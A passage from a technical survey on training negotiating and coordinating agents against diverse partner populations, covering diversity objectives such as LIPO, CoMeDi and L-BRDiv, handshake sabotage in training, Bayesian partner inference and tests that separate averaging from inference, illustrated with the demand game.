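Negotiation competitions are another source of variety, because different programmers design the agents independently. In *Automated Configuration and Usage of Strategy Portfolios for Bargaining*, Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2022) used 20 agents from the annual Automated Negotiating Agents Competition for training and 16 others for testing. They used 56 training problems and 28 test problems, counting each side of a problem separately. The agents exchange offers on several issues without knowing each other's preferences, and get no deal if they take longer than 60 seconds.

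The training and test sets are well separated, but not completely. One negotiation problem, EnergySmall-A, is in both, and three test agents (ParsCat2, Farma17 and CaduceusDC16) seem from their names to be related to training agents.

Renting and colleagues built a set of strategies from one flexible agent, without using reinforcement learning. The agent has 13 adjustable settings that control its demands, the offers it accepts and its search for suitable deals. A search program found the settings with the highest average payoff in training, then looked for further strategies that would do well where the existing ones did badly. Another program then learned to select a strategy based on features of the problem and the opponent. The table shows the average payoff on a scale from 0 to 1.

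| | Training set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Best single strategy from training | 0.815 | 0.742 |
| Three strategies, chosen by the program | 0.869 | 0.776 |
| Three strategies, always chosen perfectly | 0.875 | 0.832 |

In training, the program achieved 90% of the improvement possible with perfect choices. On the held-out set it achieved only 38%, even though it had data from ten earlier negotiations with each opponent. The strategies were still useful against new opponents, but the program was much worse at choosing between them.

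The researchers then ran a tournament in which their agent had to learn about its opponents as it went. It used its best single strategy for at least the first two meetings with each opponent, and only then began to choose. Its average payoff was 0.788, ahead of the runner-up's 0.752. This is a lead of 4.8%. (The paper reports 5.6%, which is the lead over the third-placed agent.)

An agent called Mamenchis recovered more surplus than the winner. It reached a deal in 99.3% of its negotiations, and the two sides' payoffs added up to 1.498 on average, counting failures, compared with 92.3% and 1.414 for the winner. However, Mamenchis took only 0.636 for itself. The aim of the competition was to maximise one's own payoff, and Renting and colleagues trained their agent to do the same, so a pool of competition agents probably contains too many hard bargainers.

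Renting later trained agents by reinforcement learning in the doctoral thesis *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025). The first pool had four simple opponents: three that conceded at different speeds, and one that made random offers and accepted anything worth more than 0.6. The trained agent did well against all four in new, randomly generated scenarios. When Renting added 14 agents from the 2022 competition to the pool and repeated the training, the results were much worse against every opponent, including the four simple ones.

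Renting's main explanation is that the agent couldn't tell its opponents apart well enough. It saw only the latest offers and how often each side had proposed each option, instead of the full history. Many competition agents also hold out until the other side gives in, and an agent learning by trial and error may rarely wait long enough to discover how to deal with them. Whatever the exact cause, adding partners can make an agent worse if it can't respond to them differently.

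The experiment varied the scenarios but used the same opponents for training and testing, so it does not support the statement in the thesis's conclusion that the agent's performance transfers to unseen opponents. In the same chapter, Renting recommends giving future agents the full history of offers and warns that competition agents may not represent the variety of real negotiators.

### Checking coverage before training

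Before training an agent against a pool, researchers can check which conventions the pool contains. In the demand game, they only need to record what each partner demands. With alternating offers, they can test each frozen partner against a script that offers it 10% in every round of one game, 20% in every round of the next, and so on. This shows the smallest share the partner accepts and how long it takes to accept it. The table shows possible results for a made-up pool of 40 partners dividing a sum of 10.

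| Partners | Number | First demand | Least accepted by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished self-play agents, even split | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Finished self-play agents, uneven split | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Untrained checkpoints | 8 | Random | Anything, at random |
| Slow conceders | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Partners that dislike being behind (α = 2) | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Despite its size, this pool includes only three firm minimum shares: 4, 5 and 6. Only two partners insist on more than half, and none insists on 7. Adding more seeds would not reliably fix this, because a split that one run in 20 reaches will be missing from a pool of 32 seeds about 19% of the time. Adding a few hand-written partners with a minimum of 7 would fill the gap.

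When the two sides have private values, researchers need to repeat the check in several scenarios. Partners that all split money evenly may still divide the hats, balls and book from the earlier example differently. Recording how partners behave on the way to a deal also helps. Renting and colleagues measured how long each opponent took to agree, how far it lowered its demands, how generous its average offer was, and how well a standard strategy did against it. Partners with nearly the same results on all these measures are probably duplicates.

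Running the same check on the held-out partners would show whether they insist on any splits that the training pool lacks.

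## Objectives that make partners differ

Researchers can fill gaps in a partner population automatically by adding a diversity objective, a term in the training objective that rewards members of the population for differing from one another. Most versions have the form

Total score = sum of the members' self-play rewards + α × diversity

Here self-play means that a member plays with a copy of itself or with the policy it trained with, and α sets how much diversity counts. Without the self-play rewards, a set of incompetent agents could score well. An objective can measure diversity by how the members act, how poorly they score with one another, or whether they need different best responses. Researchers designed nearly all of these objectives for cooperative games, where both players receive the same reward, J.

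### Rewarding different behaviour

A trajectory is the full record of one game, with every situation and action in order. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reward partners for producing different trajectories. They train n partners, π₁ to πₙ, alongside a common best response, BR, which is the agent they want to use in the end. Training maximises

J(BR, BR) + sum over i of [J(BR, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ, πᵢ)] + α × JSD

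JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how clearly a trajectory shows which partner produced it:

JSD = (1/n) × sum over i of E[log(Pᵢ(τ) / P̄(τ))]

Pᵢ(τ) is the probability that partner i produces trajectory τ, P̄(τ) is that probability averaged over all partners, and E is the average over partner i's games. JSD is zero when all partners behave identically and reaches its maximum, log n, when no two partners ever produce the same trajectory. A single unusual step in a long game can be enough to reach the maximum, so Lupu and colleagues add a setting that compares actions over shorter stretches, where one odd step has little effect.

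Lupu and colleagues first tried the method in a game where one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell. Two of the ten rows give the full reward of 1 with the first column, while each of the others gives it only with a column of its own. The first column is therefore compatible with more partners than any other. They trained 50 best responses to diverse populations, 50 to ordinary populations and 50 agents on their own. All of them earned the full reward in self-play. In cross-play, the best responses to diverse populations still earned it, but the other agents did only slightly better than chance.

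Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) then tested agents in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see every hand except their own. Agents trained with Other-Play averaged 23.65 in cross-play. Training best responses to a pool of such agents barely changed the average, at 23.66. Adding the diversity term, which made the partners in the pool differ, raised it to 24.09, close to the self-play score of 24.22.

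Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, use a simpler measure. They average the members' policies into one policy π̄ and reward its entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. At each step, a member earns

R − α log π̄(action)

where R is the ordinary reward. A member therefore earns more for actions that the population as a whole rarely takes. This is cheap to compute, but it doesn't distinguish differences between members from randomness within each one. Suppose one pair in the demand game always splits 6–4 and another always splits 4–6. Two pairs whose players all demand 4 or 6 at random have the same population entropy, though they recover only 7 out of 10 on average. JSD separates the two cases because, as *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) explains, it rewards broad coverage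 by the population and compact behaviour by each member.

Zhao and colleagues tested their agents in five Overcooked kitchens. When paired with a model of human play, their agents, trained on a population of five, did better in every kitchen than agents trained by trajectory diversity or by fictitious co-play with ten partners. When paired with people, they did about as well on average as two people playing together. Part of the improvement came from a second change, which made the agent practise more often with difficult partners. Results got worse without it. Some of the extra variety in the population also looks useless, such as a partner that throws an onion into a random spot.

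Partners can behave very differently while following the same convention. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives the example of two pairs of cooks who walk different routes but divide the work in the same way, so any cook can replace any other. The paper also introduces a game in which two players each choose left or right several times without seeing the other's choices. Many combinations earn one reward, and only one convention earns the other. A method that rewarded different behaviour usually found several versions of the common solution and missed the rare one.

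In a single round of the demand game, the trajectory consists only of the demands, so nine members with full self-play reward and the maximum JSD would, between them, cover all nine whole-number splits. With alternating offers, the same objective could produce one partner that opens at 9 and another that opens at 8, but both settle for 5. In Deal or No Deal, it could produce partners that differ only in their wording.

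### Rewarding low cross-play

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, measure diversity by how badly members do together. Their method, LIPO, maximises

sum over i of J(i, i) − α × sum over i ≠ j of J(i, j)

Two cooks who differ only in the routes they walk gain nothing under this formula, because they still do well together. Charakorn and colleagues prove that policies incompatible in this sense can't be similar.

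LIPO trains all members at once, which can make training unstable (*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, 2025). Sarkar and colleagues' CoMeDi trains members one at a time and freezes each when it is finished. It also penalises a new member only for its cross-play with the most compatible earlier member, rather than its total cross-play with all of them. In the game of left and right choices, the second member trained this way consistently found the rare convention.

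The demand game shows what low cross-play would select in bargaining. Let convention k mean that seat 1 demands k and seat 2 demands 10 − k, where k is a whole number from 1 to 9. Every convention earns 10 in self-play, so only cross-play affects the choice. As with the crossed runs A and B, one pairing of two different conventions asks for too much and the other leaves part of the surplus unclaimed. For conventions a and b, with a below b, the average joint gain is

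(10 − (b − a)) / 2

The cross-play average falls as the conventions move apart, so a population of two scores best with splits of 9–1 and 1–9, where that average is 1. Few real partners would use such splits. The language models in Affonso's tests, for example, made much more moderate demands.

An agent trained on these two partners could be even worse than one trained on a single reasonable partner. If half its partners demand 1 and half demand 9, in a single round it earns 4.5 on average by demanding 9 and only 1 by demanding 1. So it learns to demand 9, and then fails to reach a deal with anyone who demands more than 1.

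A larger population helps, but how much depends on the rule. The table shows seat 1's demand in each convention. The last column follows CoMeDi's rule of comparing a new member with its most compatible predecessor. It assumes that ordinary self-play first finds the even split.

| Members | Lowest total cross-play | CoMeDi's rule, in order of training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 9 | 5, 9 |
| 3 | 1, 9 and any one between them | 5, 9, 1 |
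| 4 | 1, 2, 8, 9 | 5, 9, 1, 3 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 8, 9 and any one between 2 and 8 | 5, 9, 1, 3, 7 |
| 8 | All except 5 | All except one even number |

Minimising total cross-play adds conventions from the two ends of the range inward, and a population of eight includes every convention except the even split. CoMeDi's rule spreads the conventions across the whole range because it places each new member as far as possible from its nearest neighbour.

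If players can demand fractions, low cross-play also exaggerates small differences. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) measures the similarity of two pairs by dividing their cross-play by their self-play. On this measure, conventions 5 and 5.01 have a similarity of only 0.4995. A population could therefore reach a low total with two clusters of almost identical conventions, one at each extreme.

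### Limiting which conventions count

One remedy is to forbid extreme splits. If every convention must leave each side at least 3, a population of two will settle on 7–3 and 3–7, with a cross-play average of 3. But these are again the most extreme splits allowed, so choosing the limit determines the population. In the demand game, researchers could just as easily write the partners by hand. Limits are more useful in games such as Deal or No Deal, which have too many possible divisions to list.

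Researchers could also admit only conventions that follow from an accepted principle of fairness, such as maximizing the players' total payoff or the payoff of the worse-off player. This would keep partners with serious disagreements about fairness but exclude those who simply insist on more for themselves.

A better approach is to weight each convention by how likely the agent is to meet it. Sarkar and colleagues derive low cross-play from a formula that does this. They score a population by how well its best-matching member does with each test partner, on average. Adding a new member improves this score by at least

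p × (its self-play reward − its cross-play with the most compatible existing member)

where p is the probability of meeting a partner like the new member. CoMeDi leaves out p, which is usually unknown. Suppose a population contains only the even split, 1% of real partners insist on 9–1 and 20% insist on 6–4. The 9–1 convention is worth 0.01 × (10 − 3) = 0.07, while 6–4 is worth 0.2 × (10 − 4.5) = 1.1. Without p, the order is reversed. Even rough estimates of p from human negotiations would prevent the worst choices.

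### Requiring different best responses

An agent needs to learn a new response only if some partner requires it. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) defines a coverage set as a set of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. In the demand game with whole-number demands, the minimum coverage set consists of the demands from 1 to 9, since the best response to a partner who demands d is to demand 10 − d.

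An earlier method, BRDiv, pairs each partner i with an intended agent i and maximises

sum over i of J(i, i) + α × sum over i ≠ j of [J(i, i) − J(j, i)] + α × sum over i ≠ j of [J(i, i) − J(i, j)]

The first index is the agent and the second is the partner. Both differences reward a pair for doing better together than either member does with someone else's intended partner. But Rahman and colleagues show that BRDiv and LIPO can both miss conventions, whatever the value of α. In one of their games, two agents each walk to one of four corners, A to D. They earn 10 if they meet at A or B, 8 if they meet at C or D, 6 if one goes to A or B and the other to C or D, and 0 otherwise. A population with one convention for each corner has a LIPO score of 36 − 48α. A population with two copies of the convention for A and two of the convention for B scores 40 − 40α, which is higher for every positive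 α, although its agents never go to C or D.

Their own method, L-BRDiv, replaces the fixed weight with conditions. Each intended pair has to beat every crossed pair that includes one of its members by at least a small margin τ:

J(i, i) ≥ J(j, i) + τ and J(i, i) ≥ J(i, j) + τ

Training puts more weight on a condition while the population violates it and less once the population satisfies it. L-BRDiv was the only method that found all four corners. In a foraging game with six possible orders for collecting three objects, it found five orders in three runs and four in another. Rahman and colleagues trained agents against each population and tested them with hand-written partners. The agents trained against L-BRDiv's population did significantly better in three of the four games. In the fourth, where all corners give the same reward and a mismatch gives none, those trained against BRDiv's did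 slightly better.

In the demand game, BRDiv would lead to the same extreme splits as LIPO, because every exact split has the same self-play reward. L-BRDiv requires only a minimum loss in cross-play. With τ = 1 and J as the joint gain, any set of different whole-number splits satisfies its conditions, so 4, 5 and 6 score as well as 1, 5 and 9. A population of nine has to include every split. L-BRDiv therefore removes the reward for extreme splits, but a small population could still end up with them by chance.

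### Sabotage

Members can also achieve low cross-play scores by recognising strangers and playing badly on purpose, which is known as sabotage. Sarkar and colleagues describe how this works in Overcooked. A cook starts the game by putting a plate in an odd place, a signal they call a handshake. A partner from the same training run picks it up, and the two then work normally. If the plate stays where it is, the cook stops helping. The handshake barely lowers self-play scores, but it makes two nearly identical conventions look completely incompatible.

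Bargainers who alternate offers could do the same. One pair might open with a demand of 8.3 and another with 8.7, before each settles on the even split. If each player refuses every offer from anyone who doesn't know the right reply, the cross-play average is 0. This is lower than the average of 1 for the splits 9–1 and 1–9, even though this population has only one convention. An agent training with these partners would also have to find each secret reply by chance before it could learn anything.

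CoMeDi's remedy is called mixed play. Some training games begin with a random mixture of moves from self-play and cross-play, then switch without warning to self-play for the rest of the game. Only the second part counts towards the reward. A failed handshake no longer tells a member that it is playing with a stranger, so sabotage would hurt its own reward. The full objective for a new member n is

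J(n, n) − α J(n, m) + β J_mixed(n, m)

where m is the most compatible earlier member.

Sarkar and colleagues tested different values of β in a game with two players on a line of five positions. Both have to move every turn, and they earn a high reward for landing on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty.

| β | Self-play score of second convention | Cross-play with first convention | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
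|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% |

With β at 0.5, the second convention was perfect in self-play and different from the first. With β at 1, it followed the same path as the first in 24% of crossed games, so too much mixed play reduces diversity.

In a study with 25 people in a ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen, agents trained with CoMeDi's population scored 3.68. Agents trained with a population optimised for low cross-play without mixed play scored 2.48, those trained with a population optimised for different behaviour scored 2.24, and self-play agents scored 2.08. Of the 25 people, 20 mainly followed the convention that plain self-play had found, though nobody followed a single convention throughout.

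Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) remove the signal differently in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*. Their method, ADVERSITY, reinterprets a player's observations by assuming different hidden cards, so that the same observations could equally well have come from self-play. Sarkar and colleagues note that this doesn't work in games without hidden information. It also doesn't suit the basic demand game, which ends before either player learns anything. In Deal or No Deal, private values could replace the hidden cards, since an odd offer might come from a familiar partner with unusual values.

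Rahman and colleagues object to removing saboteurs at all, because an agent may meet some in practice. This is a reasonable concern in bargaining, where people walk away from offers they find insulting. But a partner that refuses a low offer is different from one that refuses everything after a failed handshake. To tell them apart, researchers can offer the partner more than it accepts from its own copy and see whether it takes the offer, as a hard bargainer would.

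*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) shows that agents can sabotage a partner without using a handshake. In the game below, one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The two sensible conventions are A with C and B with E. If the first pair replaces C with D, its self-play reward falls by 0.1, but one of the rewards for pairing players across conventions falls from 0 to −1. This change raises LIPO's score whenever α is above 0.1, even though D is worse than C whatever the other player does. Mixed play can't prevent this, because the game has no earlier moves that could show a player that its partner is unfamiliar.

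Lauffer and colleagues instead require every member to be a best response to at least one possible partner, which excludes D. They approximate this in four steps:

1. Give each member a manipulator, an extra policy used only in training.
2. Train the member to earn as much as it can with its manipulator, so that it gets no reward for making others fail.
3. Train the manipulator to steer the member's learning towards high self-play and low cross-play across the population.
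4. Discard the manipulators.

In a small Overcooked kitchen, the resulting members scored 240 in both self-play and cross-play. CoMeDi's members scored 220 in self-play and 2 in cross-play, and members trained on low cross-play alone scored 240 and 1.25. The low cross-play scores came from sabotage, as agents stood in front of the plates to block their partner. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen has very little genuine diversity. This conclusion is doubtful because they also found a partner in the same kitchen that scored only 4.6 with a self-play agent, mainly because it walked around in the opposite direction. Their training method also includes some practice between members, which may have taught the members to adapt to such differences.

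The best-response condition doesn't formally rule out handshakes, because a member that refuses to cooperate after a failed handshake is still a best response to a partner that always completes it. In practice, training does little to encourage this refusal, since each member is trained only to raise its own reward. The method also takes about three times as long to run as ordinary low-cross-play training.

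### Whose payoff counts

In bargaining, the partner population depends on whether researchers define J as the joint gain, the learning agent's payoff or the partner's payoff. Suppose they want three seat 2 partners that require different best responses, and they keep the set with the highest self-play total. If they count the learning agent's payoff, they get partners who demand 1, 2 and 3. If they count the partners' own payoffs, the demands are 9, 8 and 7. If they count the joint gain, all sets of three splits tie.

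L-BRDiv's conditions don't work when applied to the learning agent's payoff. The second condition requires an agent to earn more with its intended partner than with another partner, but an agent that demands 4 earns 4 both from its intended partner, who demands 6, and from a partner who demands 5.

Lauffer and colleagues write their diversity objective with each member's own payoff, U:

sum over i of [U(i, i) − λ × the average of U(i, j) over j ≠ i]

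They set λ to 0.25. If every member plays both seats, the members' own payoffs in cross-play add up to the joint gain, so the objective again favours 9–1 and 1–9. Requiring best responses doesn't exclude these splits either, because demanding 9 is the best response to a partner who demands 1.

None of the experiments described above involved dividing a surplus. Recent work has mostly stayed with cooperation: *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026), for example, combines trajectory diversity with altered rewards for cooperative tasks. The closest test is a small game in the appendix of Lauffer and colleagues, where the first number is the row player's payoff:

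| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

As in bargaining, each player prefers a different equilibrium. Ordinary low-cross-play training produced one reasonable pair and one that used the sabotage option, E. With the best-response requirement, training found both equilibria. This is encouraging, but the game has only two good conventions and neither is extreme, so it doesn't test the main problem in the demand game. (The paper also states elsewhere that it applies this method only to cooperative games.)

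Another of their experiments, using the game of chicken, shows a risk of training against hostile partners when interests conflict. In this game, each player does best by being aggressive while the other gives way, but both do badly if both are aggressive. An adversary trained to minimise the learner's payoff always chose the aggressive action, and the learner always gave way. The best-response requirement made no difference, because aggression is the rational response to a player who gives way.

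Lauffer and colleagues also train agents with partners that maximise regret, the gap between what the agent earns and what another agent could have earned with the same partner. They tested this in a cooperative game of matching coloured coins, in which the players couldn't see each other's position. With a partner trained to maximise regret, the self-play agent scored 0.16, the agent from a diverse population scored 0.25 and the agent trained with such partners scored 0.84.

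In the demand game, measuring regret in the agent's own payoff would reduce the emphasis on extreme partners. An agent that always demands 5 gets nothing from a partner who demands 9, but it could have earned only 1, so its regret is 1. With a partner who demands 6, it could have earned 4, so training would concentrate on this more moderate partner. But a partner who demands 1 also creates a regret of 4, because the agent settles for 5 when it could have taken 9, so the same training would teach the agent to exploit generous partners.

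## Averaging or inference: what training on a mix rewards

After building a partner population, researchers usually train one agent to maximize its average payoff against it. This objective can reward either averaging or partner inference, depending on how much the agent can observe before it has to commit.

### One objective, two kinds of agent

Call a partner's complete bargaining rule its type, θ, and let p(θ) be the fraction of the population with that type. As in fictitious co-play, training searches for the policy π with the highest

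sum over θ of p(θ) × V(π, θ)

where V(π, θ) is the agent's average payoff with a partner of type θ.

In a single round of the demand game, the policy comes down to one demand, d. If the sum is 10 and a partner of type θ demands θ, the agent's payoff u(d, θ) is d when d + θ is at most 10, and zero otherwise. Training then selects

d* = the demand d with the highest sum over θ of p(θ) × u(d, θ)

This is the best response to the mix, and an agent that follows it is averaging.

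In a longer game, the agent can replace the fixed proportions p(θ) with a belief that changes as it sees more. Bayes' rule gives the belief after a history h of observed moves:

b(θ | h) = p(θ) × L(h | θ) / [sum over all types θ′ of p(θ′) × L(h | θ′)]

L(h | θ) is the probability that a partner of type θ would have made the moves in h, found by multiplying the probabilities of its separate moves. The agent then takes the action a with the highest

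sum over θ of b(θ | h) × Q(h, a, θ)

Q(h, a, θ) is the payoff the agent can expect with a partner of type θ if it takes action a now and then follows its best plan, updating its belief as it goes.

*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015) defines a version in which the user supplies the list of possible types. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) prove in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* that the agent's predictions eventually become accurate if the partner keeps to one type, the list is complete, and the agent starts by giving every type on it some probability.

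An agent can also learn to infer its partner's type by trial and error. Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* that a policy with access to the whole history that earns the highest possible average reward over the population already makes the best use of its belief about its partner. Such a policy, called Bayes-optimal, gives up reward to learn about its partner only when the expected gain later in the same game is larger.

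Computing this policy exactly is impossible in most games, so Zintgraf and colleagues train one network to form a belief by predicting the partner's future moves, and another to act on that belief. The two networks worked better than a single network with memory. In one test, which involved a conflict of interest, agents played 13 repetitions of chicken with partners who switched to tit-for-tat after one, two or three swerves.

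Agents can sometimes learn to make inferences through ordinary training, without a separate belief network. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained agents with memory on simple tasks, such as choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The agents came to behave like Bayes-optimal ones, and their internal computations were similar too. But Ni and colleagues write that a single agent trained on a whole population of partners tends to learn a fixed generalist policy.

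These two findings are compatible because the theory describes the best policy an agent could learn, while actual training may not reach that policy or may give the agent too little information, as probably happened with Renting's negotiating agent.

### Partners who demand 4, 5 or 6

Suppose a third of the partners demand 4, a third demand 5 and a third demand 6. The table shows what the agent earns in a single round.

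| Agent's demand | Partner demands 4 | Partner demands 5 | Partner demands 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The trained agent therefore demands only 4 from every partner, including those who would have let it take 6. It always reaches a deal, and the pair recovers 90% of the surplus on average.

As in the earlier example with a rare convention, the compromise depends on the mix of partners. Here, demanding 5 becomes better than demanding 4 once fewer than 20% of them demand 6. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) notes that there is little research on how the distribution of training partners affects robustness.

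Now suppose the agent plays ten rounds with the same partner and sees the partner's demand after each one. It can demand 4 in the first round, then 6, 5 or 4 to fit what it saw. The later rounds earn 5 on average, so the average over all ten is

(4 + 9 × 5) / 10 = 4.9

An agent that knows its partner's type from the start earns 5 per round. An agent that has to learn the type earns an average of 5 − 1/T per round over T rounds. With two rounds it earns 4.5, halfway between the averaging agent's 4 and the informed agent's 5. The share of the surplus that the pair recovers rises less than the agent's own payoff, from 90% to 99%, because the averaging agent already reached a deal every time.

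Inference is harder if the agent sees only whether there was a deal. Demanding 4 always succeeds, so the agent learns nothing from it. The best plan for ten rounds is to demand 5 first. If that fails, the partner must want 6, and the agent demands 4 from then on. If it succeeds, the agent tries 6 next and returns to 5 if that fails. This plan earns 4.67 per round on average. Demanding 5 first earns no more than demanding 4 every round if there are only two rounds, but it earns more once there are three.

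Partners may also be inconsistent. Suppose each partner makes its usual demand 80% of the time and each of the other two demands 10% of the time. After seeing one demand of 4, the agent should be 80% sure that 4 is the partner's usual demand. But demanding 5 would still earn more on average in the next round than demanding 6 (4.15 versus 3.96). A second 4 raises the belief to 97% and makes 6 the better demand. An agent that infers well may therefore change its demands gradually, which could look like weak adaptation to someone who sees only a few rounds.

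### Failures outside the training mix

The agent in this example has trained only with partners that never adapt and that demand 4, 5 or 6. Its good scores may not carry over to other partners, including copies of itself.

Two averaging agents each demand 4, which leaves 2 unclaimed. Together they recover 80% of the surplus, less than either does on average with its training partners.

Agents that adapt can do much worse. Suppose each agent starts by demanding 4 and then always plays the best response to its partner's last demand. With the training partners, this simple rule earns the full 4.9. Two copies both demand 4 in the first round, so both demand 6 in the second, return to 4 in the third, and continue in this way:

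| Round | Demands | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 + 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 + 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 + 6 | 0 |

They recover 40% of the surplus. Each is responding correctly to what the other did last, but the other is about to change.

Bayes' rule doesn't necessarily prevent this. If the agent assumes that partners always repeat the same demand, and a partner demands 4 and then 6, every type on the agent's list has a likelihood of zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Albrecht and colleagues give a similar example, in which the partner's type is redrawn at random each round and the belief becomes undefined once the partner has behaved in two incompatible ways.

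Allowing for inconsistent partners keeps the agent's belief defined, but the result depends heavily on how inconsistent it expects them to be. If it expects the usual demand 90% of the time and each of the others 5%, two copies still alternate between 4 and 6 and recover 40%. If it expects 80% and 10%, both copies cautiously move to 5 in the second round and stay there, recovering 98% over ten rounds. They reach the even split by luck, since neither has inferred that the other is adapting.

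One remedy is random hesitation. Suppose each agent repeats its previous demand half the time instead of responding to its partner. In each round, there is then an even chance that one copy demands 4 and the other demands 6. After that they stay in agreement, with chance having decided which copy gets the larger share. With the fixed training partners, hesitation delays the agent's adjustment by about one round and lowers its score from 4.9 to about 4.8, which seems a small loss.

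Developers can also include learning agents in the population, as Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues did for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026).

A partner that demands 7 causes a different failure. Suppose the agent treats this partner as the closest type it knows, a 6, and demands 4. The demands add up to 11, so both sides get nothing each round, although the agent could have earned 3. More evidence won't help if the agent only compares the types on its list. Albrecht and colleagues write that beliefs measure how likely the types are relative to one another and are "no measure of truth".

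In one example, an agent has to choose the same side as its partner, who alternates between left and right. The agent's only hypothesis is that the partner alternates in the opposite order, so it picks the wrong side every time while expecting to succeed.

Matching a new partner to the closest known type may work reasonably well in cooperative games. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes TALENTS, a cooking agent that sorts recorded play into types, learns a response to each, and then tracks which type best predicts its current partner's play. According to the paper, the agent is guaranteed to do no worse with a truly new partner than the best response to the closest type seen in training. That response is probably still useful in a kitchen, but in the demand game, the best response to a partner who demands 6 earns nothing from one who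 demands 7, so the guarantee is worthless there.

The agent loses much less from mistakes in the other direction. If it treats a partner who demands 3 as one who demands 4, it demands 6, gets it, and leaves only 1 unclaimed. An agent that is unsure whether it knows its partner's type therefore has good reason to ask for a little less. Standard training doesn't teach this caution. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew the uncertainty they faced, and proposes changes to training that make agents react to their own lack of knowledge.

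Albrecht and colleagues suggest testing each hypothesis during play:

1. Simulate the moves that a partner of the assumed type would have made in the same situations.
2. Score the real and simulated moves by how well they fit the assumed type.
3. Reject the type if its own simulated moves would rarely produce a difference as large as the observed one.

A single demand of 7 is enough to rule out partners who always demand 4, 5 or 6, so the statistics matter mainly when partners are inconsistent. The agent also needs a fallback for when it has rejected every type. One option the paper mentions is the maximin strategy, which has the best worst-case payoff. If the partner can demand up to 9, this means demanding only 1, whereas the agent would earn 3 by fitting its demand to the 7 it saw.

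### Telling inference from averaging

A few tests can show which kind of agent training has produced, but a good average score can't. The table shows average payoffs per round over ten rounds for two agents from the example. One always demands 4, and the other starts with 4 and then plays the best response to its partner's last demand.

| Test | Always demands 4 | Responds to last demand |
|---|---|---|
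| Partners who demand 4, 5 or 6 | 4 | 4.9 |
| Held-out partner who demands 7 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Partner who demands 4 for five rounds, then 6 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Partners who demand 4, 5 or 6, with the history hidden | 4 | 4 |

An agent that has memorised three replies and an agent that has learned to subtract the partner's demand from 10 both earn 4.9 in training, so training doesn't favour either. With a held-out partner who demands 7, the memorising agent may earn nothing, while the subtracting agent earns 2.7. A demand of 5.5 would be an easier test because it falls within the range seen in training.

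*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent with held-out partners in the cooking game. The agent could tell its partner whether to prepare ingredients or serve soup, and partners differed in how fast they were at each task. Partners had to wait 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps between actions in training, and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in testing. The agent gave the new partners suitable tasks. However, most of the new wait times are close to familiar ones, so this is more like testing with a demand of 5.5 than with a demand of 7.

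When its partner changes mid-game, an averaging agent carries on as before, while an agent that infers what its partner is like should do badly for a short time and then recover. Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced a partner who was fast at one task with a partner who was fast at the other, halfway through the game. Soup production recovered after the change, and the agent moved the new partner to the task it was better at. They had changed partners in half of the training games, so the agent had learned that this could happen.

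Without such training, an agent can become too sure of its first impression. Suppose the agent that expects partners to make their usual demand 80% of the time sees five demands of 4, then meets a partner who always demands 6. Bayes' rule keeps it demanding 6 for the next five rounds, and it gets nothing in any of them. TALENTS avoids this with a fixed-share update, which spreads a small fraction of the belief evenly over all types after every step. If the agent in the demand game spreads 10% of its belief this way each round, it fails once and then demands 4. When researchers swapped the partner halfway through a cooking game, a version of TALENTS without this step failed to update its belief and earned less in the second half.

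Hiding earlier rounds from the agent can test whether it uses them. If its score doesn't fall, it wasn't using them. A drop is harder to interpret, because an agent that has always had a history may behave strangely without one. Training a separate agent without memory on the same population gives a fairer comparison.

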